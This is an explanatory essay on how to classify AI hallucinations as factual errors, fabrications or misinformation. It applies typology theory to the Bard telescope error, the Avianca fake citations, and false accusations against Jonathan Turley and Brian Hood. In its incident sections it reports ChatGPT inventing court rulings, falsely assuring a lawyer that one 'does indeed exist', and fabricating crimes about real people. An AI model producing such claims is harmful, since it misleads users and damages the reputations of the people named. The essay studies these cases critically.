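# Factual errors, fabrication and misinformation: how to classify AI hallucinations

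## The three categories and what a sound classification requires

An AI hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that contradicts, or is not supported by, the source used to check it. That source may be a document supplied with the question, a database, or the state of the world on a given date. The term comes up mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Guides for general readers commonly sort hallucinations into factual errors, fabricated information and misinformation. Because one answer can mix true and false sentences, a careful classification labels each claim separately. A claim is the smallest part of an output that can be judged true or false by itself.

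### How a model comes to write something false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers collect a large body of text, the training data, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks a less probable token. Koss (2024), in a guide for the technology site Built In, warns that a higher temperature makes hallucination more likely.

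A language model does not check a sentence against the world as it predicts each token. Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that accuracy is not an explicit goal of token prediction. The output is accurate only to the extent that the probable continuation is also the true one. Suppose a sentence begins with the title of an obscure novel, followed by "was first published in". The model can easily predict that a year comes next, because the training data contain thousands of similar sentences. If the training data mention the book often, the right year will probably stand out as the most likely. If they mention it once or never, several years may get similar probabilities, and the sentence reads equally well with any of them.

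This is why fluency is such weak evidence of accuracy, and why Maguire, in *What is an AI hallucination?*, a university library's help page, denies that a hallucination is an example of the tool working incorrectly. Christopher Riesbeck, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, went further and told Built In that generative models are "always hallucinating". This is useless as a definition, because a word that applies to every output can't distinguish one output from another. But it is right about the mechanism, since models produce true and false sentences by the same procedure. Koss's summary, that all a model does is predict the next word, omits that developers also refine chatbots with feedback from human testers. This feedback changes which continuations a model is likely to produce, but it does not add a step at which the model looks anything up.

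Retrieval systems look up information for the model. MongoDB, a database company that sells retrieval tools, describes in its guide to hallucinations a system that searches a collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the question, ranks them with a second program, and gives the best ones to the model along with the question. This helps most with private records and with events after the training data's cutoff date. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the retrieved page may be wrong or irrelevant, and Cossio notes that a model may ignore good evidence it has been given and draw an unjustified inference from its training data.

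### The list in popular guides

Koss gives the fullest version of the popular list, with four groups:

- Factual inaccuracies are statements whose gist may rest on reality while the particulars are wrong, such as a chatbot's false claim about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system.
- Fabricated information has no basis in fact at all. Koss mentions web addresses, code libraries, people, books and research papers that do not exist, and the invented court decisions that a New York lawyer filed.
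- Harmful misinformation, in Koss's use, means false stories about real people, pieced together from true and untrue fragments, such as the accusations that ChatGPT produced against a law professor and an Australian mayor.
- "Weird or creepy answers" are merely strange, like the declaration of love that Bing's chatbot made to a newspaper columnist.

The last group does not fit well with Koss's own definition of a hallucination as inaccurate information presented as true, because a declaration of love makes no claim that anyone could look up. Without that group, the list contains the three familiar categories. The University of Illinois Library's *Introduction to Generative AI* includes much the same three in its definition, "incorrect, misleading, or nonexistent content".

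Sources define the third category, misinformation, less consistently than the other two. Jungco (2024), in *What Is an AI Hallucination*, uses "misinformation generation" for cases where an AI fabricates information and presents it as factual, which is more or less Koss's second category, fabrication. Jungco's other types are false positives, such as a spam filter flagging an important email, and false negatives, such as an imaging tool missing a tumour. AgentWiki's *Harmful Misinformation Hallucination*, a page of no great authority but typical of the genre, reserves the term for false output that endangers someone's health, safety, legal standing, finances or reputation. It explicitly distinguishes the category by its consequences, not its mechanism. Bad advice about poisonous mushrooms would fit that definition, but Koss treats such advice as a consequence of hallucination, not a type.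 MongoDB lists six types and has no misinformation category.

Defining the terms removes some of this confusion. A factual error is a false claim about something that exists. A fabrication is a claim that presents a non-existent person, work, event or quotation as real. Misinformation is false or misleading content that reaches people and may mislead them, though writers disagree on whether it has to spread and whether intent matters. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, defines it as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. Under that definition, all factual errors and fabrications are misinformation.

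### The rules of classification

A typology is a set of categories with stated rules for assigning cases to them. Frické's 2016 encyclopedia article *Logical division* gives three tests for a good one, taken from a 1918 logic handbook: the classes must not overlap, together they must cover everything being divided, and each division must have a single basis, meaning one respect in which the things differ. *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument*, an introductory textbook, adds the practical demands that the rules be easy to understand and apply and that the scheme suit its purpose.

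The textbook's example of a bad scheme is a set of toy shelves, one for stuffed toys, one for red things and one for Lego. The shelves work until someone has to put away a red stuffed toy, which belongs on two shelves but can sit on only one. Reading the labels more carefully will not help, because one shelf is defined by colour and the others by kind of toy. Frické adds that a mixed scheme can work for years by luck. A British classification of learners once divided them into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. This mixes age, family and occupation, so a housewife with a child fits more than one category.

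MongoDB's guide has the same fault. In its hypothetical example, a financial analyst's AI-written report lists no legal action against a borrower, although a court ruled against the borrower six months earlier. MongoDB first classifies this as fabrication, because the AI "invented" a clean legal record. Later, it uses the same report as an example of "data lag", its type for answers based on outdated training data. Both labels could be right, since one concerns the content of the statement and the other its cause. But anyone counting errors by the guide's six types would have to choose a type for this report arbitrarily or count it twice.

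Categories can overlap even when a classification uses a single basis. Dividing magazines by subject into scientific, literary and mathematical fails because mathematical magazines are also scientific. Factual errors and fabrications can overlap in the same way. If "factual error" means any false statement, every fabrication is a factual error. The overlap disappears only if the term is limited to false claims about things that exist.

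Coverage is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a hallucination. MongoDB includes answers that contradict themselves and answers that are accurate but irrelevant to the question. The three popular categories have no obvious place for either. A designer can define hallucination to exclude such outputs, or add the catch-all class that Frické describes, "everything else". If many cases end up in that class, the named categories are incomplete.

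To show how people can apply the same rules differently, the textbook describes a farmhand who has to put big potatoes in one basket and small ones in another. With potatoes of every size, two workers will fill the baskets differently unless someone fixes a boundary. Categories such as "harmful" and "weird" have the same problem.

Frické finds that strict division works best for artificial classes that people devise for a purpose, such as income bands or file types. Categories of AI error look more like these than like biological species, so whoever devises them can define them cleanly. Frické concedes that real categories are often less tidy, though this does little to defend the popular list. Biologists gave up classifying species by single shared characteristics, partly because members of a species often have some of the typical traits and lack others, and followers of Wittgenstein hold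 that many useful classes rest on loose family resemblance.

### Tags and exclusive counts

Having one basis per division does not mean having one division. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

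Here n is the number of dimensions, Dᵢ is one of them, and the Cᵢⱼ are its kᵢ possible values. Every object must have exactly one value in every dimension. In Frické's example, a jeweller sorts rings once by price and once by gemstone, so a ring can be both expensive and a diamond ring.

A classification of false statements could use two dimensions, whether the thing described exists and whether the statement could hurt someone. Together they give four combinations: a harmless wrong date, a dangerous wrong dose, a harmless invented book and a damaging invented crime. The popular list has three categories for these four combinations, and the damaging invented crime fits two of them equally well.

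Tags are the loosest form of the same idea. Each tag is a dimension with two values, yes and no, and a case may carry several. Overlap between tags does no damage. It does damage when someone forces each case into one category and then reports shares. Suppose 100 false statements comprise 60 wrong details about real things and 40 inventions, and that 25 of the inventions could hurt someone. With tags the figures are 60, 40 and 25. They add up to 125, and each of them is correct. With exclusive categories the result depends on which question the annotator asks first:

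| Method | Factual error | Fabrication | Harmful misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| One label each, harm first | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| One label each, existence first | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Fabrication falls from 40 to 15, or harm from 25 to zero, even though the statements haven't changed. A written priority rule would at least make the numbers repeatable, but readers who didn't know the rule would still misread them.

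The dimensions to record depend on the typology's purpose, which Nickerson and colleagues want the designer to decide first. For example, they would sort computers differently for buyers who care about processing power than for buyers who care about how they will use the machine. They also want enough dimensions to tell the cases apart, but few enough for a person to keep in mind.

Researchers who publish taxonomies often skip this work. Nickerson and colleagues reviewed 73 papers proposing taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They classed 24 as based on intuition and found that 30 identified no method. Eight years later, in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) found that 48% of the taxonomy papers they reviewed made clear whether the categories excluded one another, and 37% made clear whether they covered every case.

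### Academic lists of hallucinations

Researchers have not used the word "hallucination" consistently. In 2024, Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications on natural language processing, the field that builds language software, and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents an instrument for assessing how reliable a model seems to its users, reports that the audit found shifting definitions and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it. Maleki and colleagues, also in 2024, searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage either. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites such critiques as the reason it defines its terms before measuring anything.

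Cossio's taxonomy of 2025 shows what this does to a list of types. One of its tables puts fourteen types in a single column. Some of them answer quite different questions, as a selection of headings from the text makes plain:

| Heading in Cossio | What decides membership | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect facts | Conflict with established information | Thomas Edison invented the internet |
| Fabricated entities | The thing does not exist | Unicorns in Atlantis |
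| Adversarial attacks | The cause | False details that a user planted in the prompt |
| Contextual inconsistencies | Conflict with, or additions to, the supplied text | A detail about the Nile that the text did not contain |
| Temporal disorientation | A mistake involving time | Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016 |
| Ethical violations | The harm | A false accusation against a professor |
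| Code generation | The task | Code that is wrong or makes no sense |

Non-existent court cases appear under fabricated entities, and bogus judicial decisions appear again under legal inaccuracies, which Cossio groups with ethical violations. Adversarial attacks are listed as a kind of factual error in one chapter and as a cause of hallucination in the next. The Murakami claim is simply an incorrect fact, and the year in it is incidental.

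Cossio's list is defensible as a catalogue. It set out to gather the labels that researchers use, and Cossio acknowledges that some of them overlap and blames the lack of a unified framework for making results hard to compare. Most of the headings work as tags. But Cossio also cites earlier work to attribute 19% of identified hallucination cases to logical inconsistencies, 12% to temporal disorientation and 6% to ethical violations. These percentages are meaningful as shares of a single total only if each case was put into one category by a known rule. Cossio gives no such rule, so readers can't tell whether an invented court ruling counted as an ethical violation, a fabrication or both.

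## Sorting four well-known incidents by the three categories

Koss illustrates the popular list with an invented court ruling, a false claim about a telescope, and false stories about a law professor and a mayor. All four date from the first half of 2023, and court papers or news reports record them in detail. They should be easy to sort, since Koss picked them to show what the categories mean.

### Bard and the first picture of an exoplanet

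In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, with a sample question about what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old. Bard gave three answers. *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, a Space.com article, reports that the first two, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old, were correct. The third was that the telescope had taken "the very first pictures" of a planet beyond our solar system.

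The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system, in 2004. Webb launched in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* reproduces the correction that the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted on Twitter on 7 February, and the Reuters reporter Martin Coulter brought the mistake into the news. OPB's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023) ties the error to the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost that Wednesday. The error probably doesn't explain the whole fall. 9to5Google's *Google's Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment* describes it as only one contribution to existing doubts about Google's position in AI.

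NASA's own wording may have led to the mistake. Its September 2022 announcement began with the words "For the first time" and reported that astronomers had used Webb to photograph an exoplanet directly (NASA, 2022). NASA meant that this was a first for Webb, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that no telescope had done it before. Later in the announcement, NASA explains that the Hubble telescope had already photographed exoplanets and that the Very Large Telescope had already photographed this one, HIP 65426 b.

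Journalists also misreported this event. The subheading of Live Science's *James Webb telescope captures its first-ever direct image of an exoplanet* presents HIP 65426 b as the first exoplanet photographed in infrared light, although the earlier pictures from Chile were infrared too. The space newsletter Payload attributed Bard's error to phrasing, then wrongly wrote that nobody had imaged this planet before Webb. A garbled version of NASA's news is therefore a plausible source for Bard's claim, though the only evidence is the similar wording. Whatever the source, Koss's label of factual inaccuracy fits, because Webb exists and did photograph an exoplanet, but Bard got a detail wrong.

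### The invented rulings in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, with requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) found that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

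Six of the rulings did not exist. The lead case, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. Its docket number belongs to a different case. ChatGPT attributed the ruling to three real judges, one of whom sits on another court.

The text also gets details about real things wrong. Varghese correctly names several real rulings but cites them for points they never discuss, and it assigns one of them to the wrong appeals court. Another invented ruling, Miller v. United Airlines, concerns a real 1991 plane crash but refers to a 1992 bankruptcy petition by United, of which Castel found no public record. Most of the real cases that the lawyers cited in their own filing also failed to support their arguments, though Castel noted one exception and one partial exception.

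On 15 March, two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered Mata's side to produce copies. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the original filing without reading any of the cases it cited, then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Schwartz admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced the cases. On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as having written a fake opinion. Castel called the situation unprecedented, but other lawyers have since filed invented citations.

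### The accusation against Jonathan Turley

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT gave five, three of which appeared to be false, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023). In one of those three, ChatGPT claimed that a former student had accused Professor Jonathan Turley of Georgetown University of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. It cited and quoted a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

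Turley is a real law professor, but at George Washington University. Very little else in the story is real. Turley said no student had ever made such an accusation, the trip never took place, and the newspaper could not find the article. The only piece it found from that month mentioning Turley was about his former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Koss says ChatGPT came up with Turley's name because he had worked to stop sexual harassment, but gives no evidence for this.

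The story came to light because Volokh checked the sources. Turley wrote about the false accusation in USA Today, and within days Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it, citing his article. By late 2024 ChatGPT was cutting off any conversation that mentioned Turley's name. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter, probably a response to complaints. Turley had not sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and said the company had never contacted him.

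### The false conviction of Brian Hood

Brian Hood is an Australian mayor who once worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. People at that company and a sister company, Securency, paid bribes abroad to win banknote-printing contracts. Hood reported them. In a 2018 judgment quoted by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a judge described how his efforts met "hostility and resistance" and how he eventually lost his job. Prosecutors never charged Hood.

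ChatGPT falsely described Hood, the whistleblower, as a criminal. According to Kelly (2023) in *Ground-breaking AI defamation case*, its main false statements were that Hood faced accusations of paying bribes to Malaysian, Indonesian and Vietnamese officials from 1999 to 2005, that he pleaded guilty to two false accounting charges, and that he received a 30-month prison sentence. The length of the sentence may come from a real case. Christian Boillot, who did take part in the conspiracy, received a suspended sentence of the same length, according to Banking Day's *Final Securency conspirator sentenced*. But Boillot's offence was conspiring to offer a bribe, not false accounting, and the matching number could be a coincidence.

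Hood found out from members of the public, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that comes before a defamation case in Australia. Hood told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that OpenAI first ignored the letter and then answered aggressively, but did correct the newer version of ChatGPT and block questions about him in the older one.

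Many news reports refer to Hood's "lawsuit", and Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, even describes its settlement. There was no lawsuit. "I did not launch court action," Hood said in 2024, in remarks that Gizmodo Australia reprinted. The cost put him off, and he would have had trouble showing how many people had read the false claims. (When an American radio host did sue OpenAI over a similar falsehood, the company won, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) reports.)

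### Three questions about each incident

Each of the three categories implies a question. Is the claim false? Does the thing it describes exist? Did it mislead or harm anyone?

| Incident | Koss's category | False? | Does the thing described exist? | Misled or harmed anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Factual inaccuracy | Yes | Yes: Webb and its exoplanet picture are real | Shareholders lost money once the error was public; no sign that it deceived anyone about astronomy |
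| Avianca | Fabricated information | Yes | No for six rulings; yes for other rulings that the text misreports | Yes: two lawyers relied on it, and the court and Avianca lost time |
| Turley | Harmful misinformation | Yes | No: the accusation, trip and article are inventions about a real person | Yes: Turley called it "incredibly harmful", and Bing repeated it |
| Hood | Harmful misinformation | Yes | Yes for the scandal; no for the conviction | Hood feared for his reputation; the number of readers is unknown |

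Falsity doesn't distinguish the incidents from one another, because a true and well-supported statement would not be a hallucination.

Harm is little better as a way to sort the incidents. Bard's error came with by far the largest financial loss of the four, but Koss still classifies it as a factual inaccuracy. That loss followed from people learning that Bard was wrong, not from anyone believing it. In Hood's case, the harm would have depended on people believing the claim that he was a convicted criminal, but Wilding notes in *Test case tanks*, a comment on media law, that it would have been hard to prove that anyone beyond the first user saw it.

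Koss also says that the third category covers false information about real people. This rule includes the Turley and Hood cases and excludes the telescope error, but it also includes the fake Avianca rulings. ChatGPT attributed those opinions to real judges. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish" and listed damage to the judges' reputations among the harms. The Avianca filing therefore fits all three categories, because it misreports real rulings, presents six invented ones, and did damage, some of it to real people.

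Turley's story fits at least two categories. Koss writes that ChatGPT "fabricated a story" about him, and the accusation rested on a made-up news article, a kind of output Koss lists as fabricated information. Koss seems to have classified Turley's case by first asking whether the output was harmful, and the lawyers' case, Avianca, by first asking whether the cited material existed. Either order would be defensible if applied consistently, but asking about harm first would move Avianca into the third category, and asking about existence first would move Turley into the second.

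Labelling each claim separately removes some of the overlap. The statement that Turley taught at Georgetown is a factual error about a real person and a real university, while the article of 21 March 2018 is a fabrication. In the Avianca filing, the Varghese case is a fabrication, and assigning the real ruling to the wrong court is a factual error. Harm can't be assigned to individual claims in the same way. The Georgetown error would be trivial in a list of conference speakers, and it hurts Turley only as part of the accusation.

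Hood's story is the hardest of the four to classify, even claim by claim. ChatGPT named the right man and the right scandal but got his role in it backwards. That closely matches Koss's description of a factual inaccuracy, with a real gist and wrong particulars, yet Koss puts the story under harmful misinformation. One could equally call it a fabrication, because the guilty plea and the prison term never happened. *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023), from the legal news site Above the Law, contrasts a chatbot that garbled "a real event in someone's bio" with one that invented Turley's story "from whole cloth". Hood himself has described his case both ways. He said that ChatGPT had created the story "from scratch", in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023), and later told The Courier that "it's a real case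 and real events". Both statements are accurate, because the first is about the conviction and the second is about the scandal. A factual error is defined as a false claim about something that exists, so whether Hood's story counts as one depends on whether that "something" is the conviction or the scandal.

These four incidents probably make the overlap with harm look more common than it is, since they became famous because somebody suffered or was embarrassed. A wrong date in an answer that nobody uses harms no one. But fame doesn't explain the overlap between Turley's category and Avianca's, because any invented accusation with an invented source belongs in both.

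### The list as a teaching aid

The best defence of the scheme is that nobody offered it as a classification. Koss introduces the list, with examples, as "a few types of hallucinations one can encounter", and never claims that a case must belong to only one type. DataCamp, which teaches data skills online, explicitly says that the types in its own similar list may overlap. On this view, it is not a flaw in the scheme that Turley fits two headings.

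This is partly right, and Schwartz's testimony supports it. Before filing, or at the latest before sending the court the excerpts, Schwartz looked for Varghese and couldn't find it. He told the court he had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." Castel did not accept all of Schwartz's excuses, and a lawyer who cannot find a case should not cite it, whatever the reason. Still, a reader who had seen "fabricated information" on a list, with invented court cases as the example, would have known that a failed search might mean the case didn't exist. Readers can learn this from the list even if its categories overlap.

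But if the headings are only reminders, as this defence holds, then filing the Turley story under harmful misinformation doesn't rule out its also being a fabrication, and the headings can't be used to calculate what share of hallucinations falls into each category. The list also has no rule for settling a disagreement over where to file the Hood case.

The arrangement has a drawback even for teaching. Koss attaches the warning about invented sources to research and legal work, and the warning about reputations to stories about real people. But people exposed the accusation against Turley and the Avianca rulings in the same way, by looking up the cited source and finding nothing there. A reader who took the headings as separate problems with separate remedies might not think to look up the source cited for an accusation.

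## Choosing what an output is checked against

As Brian Hood's case showed, the label can depend on which claim is being judged, so annotators first have to identify an output's claims. They also have to choose what to check each claim against, and as of what date, because the same sentence can be true according to one source and false according to another.

### Splitting an output into claims

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied computer systems that condense a BBC article into one sentence. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A system built on an early GPT model turned this into "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. A single label for that sentence would hide most of what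 happened in it:

| Claim | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin | No, his name is Goldsmith | No |
| He sought Labour's nomination | No, he sought the Conservatives' | No |
| The election was for mayor of London | Yes | Yes |
| The election took place in 2016 | No, the article never gives the year | Yes |

*FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long answers, turns such a table into a number:

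f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 𝟙[a is supported by C], summed over every claim a in A

Here y is the output, A is the set of its claims, and C is the chosen source. The term in brackets is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The summary scores one in four against the article and two in four against the world.

The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The sentence divides naturally into one claim for each state, but one could also extract "California exists", and they see no clear point at which to stop. If only California had a ban, the two claims would score 50%, and adding claims that each state exists would raise the score to 75%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, states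 as a basic assumption that all claims have equal weight, so trivial claims like these count in full.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In another of their examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes rules for AI and wrongly mark the claim false. To detect such problems, Metropolitansky and Larson write the fullest possible version of a claim, gather evidence separately for the short and full versions, and conclude that the missing context mattered if the verdicts differ.

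Models can split an answer into claims fairly reliably. In a manual check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader could not understand without context. But splitting doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the smaller claims all came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence made the verdicts worse.

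### True but unfaithful, and true until recently

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the material or instructions that the model received. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary is factual, but whether it is faithful depends on what counts as the source. The article says that the sitting mayor would step down "next year", so a reader who knew its publication date could work out the year. Maynez and colleagues don't count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination, so the year is faithful if the publication date is part of the document and unfaithful if it isn't.

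An output can also be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to the document, they took place. Answering "Paris" would be correct but unfaithful to the document, which supports the false answer "Mars".

Their example of an outdated claim is also about the Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Games and answers that they took place in Tokyo from 23 July to 8 August 2021. It will always be true that Tokyo hosted the Games on those dates, but the answer also implies that these were the most recent Games, which was true in September 2023 and became false in the summer of 2024. Someone asking in December 2024 got a factual error, since the Tokyo Games were real but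 no longer the latest.

The right date depends on the purpose of the check. A user normally needs the answer that is correct on the day they ask, while a researcher studying what a model retained from training may prefer the day its training data end. A summary of a 2022 article should probably follow the article. Recording the date also helps distinguish outdated claims from those that were never true. For example, MongoDB's invented credit report gives a borrower a clean legal record despite a ruling six months earlier. That claim may have been true seven months earlier.

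### How the definitions changed

Researchers originally defined hallucination much more narrowly than they do now. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used the word in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which would have excluded ordinary mistranslations.

Two years later, Maynez and colleagues applied the term to any part of a summary that the document did not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented information from the document and extrinsic if it added information from elsewhere. Trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with summaries from four systems and one by the BBC's journalists. Three annotators compared each summary with its article. They agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries, depending on the system, and in 77% of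 the journalists' summaries.

Three-quarters of the journalists' summaries contained information that the article did not support, but the journalists had not made it up. Each summary was the article's introductory sentence, which often contained facts that the rest did not repeat. This is strong evidence that unsupported information is not necessarily false. For the systems, however, it usually was. After annotators checked the hallucinated summaries with Wikipedia and Google, Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed. It is also a poor guide to current models, since even in 2020 the system with the most prior training added true information most often.

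*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination the meanings that became standard. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones can't be supported or refuted from it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the hallucination is extrinsic and may be true.

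The later wording slightly moved the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. One system in the earlier study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", combining words from the article in a way the article did not confirm. Maynez and colleagues classed that as intrinsic, but under the later wording it is extrinsic unless something in the article rules it out.

Neither version works well for a chatbot that answers from memory, because there is no source document to compare the output with. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed dividing hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the output's own reasoning. An example of the second type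 is a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital is Paris, which is true but isn't a translation.

These two groups can overlap, since a summary may contradict both its source and the world. They also don't match the older pair neatly. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* notes that factuality hallucinations may be intrinsic or extrinsic and that extrinsic content is often accurate. Huang and colleagues also reworded the definition of "extrinsic" to mean content that one can't verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". Under this definition, the year 2016 is no longer extrinsic, because readers can confirm it in any encyclopedia.

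### HalluLens and the training data

Bang and colleagues changed the meaning of "extrinsic" much more. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as inconsistent with the input. Additions that the input does not support, which Ji and colleagues called extrinsic, now count as intrinsic. A factual error alone no longer counts as a hallucination. The outdated answer about Tokyo agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality. The same applies to any false statement that some part of the training data supports, which would include a popular myth.

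| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds the true year 2016 | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| "Paris", when the document has Mars | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| "Tokyo", from memory, in December 2024 | No source to compare | Factuality | Not a hallucination |
| Edison invented the light bulb, a myth found in the training data | No source to compare | Factuality | Not a hallucination |

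The change makes sense because fabrication and stale knowledge need different remedies. Declining to answer prevents a model from making things up but does not update its knowledge, whereas supplying newer documents can correct what is out of date. A developer who treats them as the same problem may choose the wrong remedy. A reader who has just learned a false date, though, is equally misled whether or not the date was in the training data.

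The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For their main test, they generate 5,000 short questions from well-regarded Wikipedia pages and count an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong or unverifiable. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, hallucinated in 45% of the answers it gave. To test models on unknown subjects, they invent names, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and ask models to describe them.

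*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits the benchmark with turning a hidden assumption about training data into "a documented approximation". That is fair, but the approximation matters. An answer that conflicts with Wikipedia may match some other page in the training data, in which case it isn't a hallucination by their own definition. In practice the short-question test measures accuracy against Wikipedia. (HALoGEN, another benchmark, uses training data to explain errors and not to define them.)

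By the same logic, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true statement, such as a lucky guess, as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it.

None of these definitions has become standard. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" in the training-data sense, *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it in the source-based sense, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts by factuality and faithfulness. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore nearly meaningless without a definition.

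### A definition with the source left open

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to end the dispute by making the source a variable. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their definition has four components:

- The reference world model, W = (S, H, R), determines what is true for the task. S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is a set of rules for which combinations of state and history are allowed. W can be a document, a database or a chess program.
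- The view function, V(W, x) ⊆ S × H, picks out the part of that world which is relevant to an input x and available to the model.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, T(x, c), gives each claim c one of three values, true, false or unknown, in light of W and P.

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false

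Suppose a user supplies the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. If W is the passage and P lets nothing override it, the reply is false and the model has hallucinated. If W is the real world and P ranks real-world facts above the passage, the same reply to the same input is true. The definition makes it clear that researchers who disagree about this case are disagreeing about W and P.

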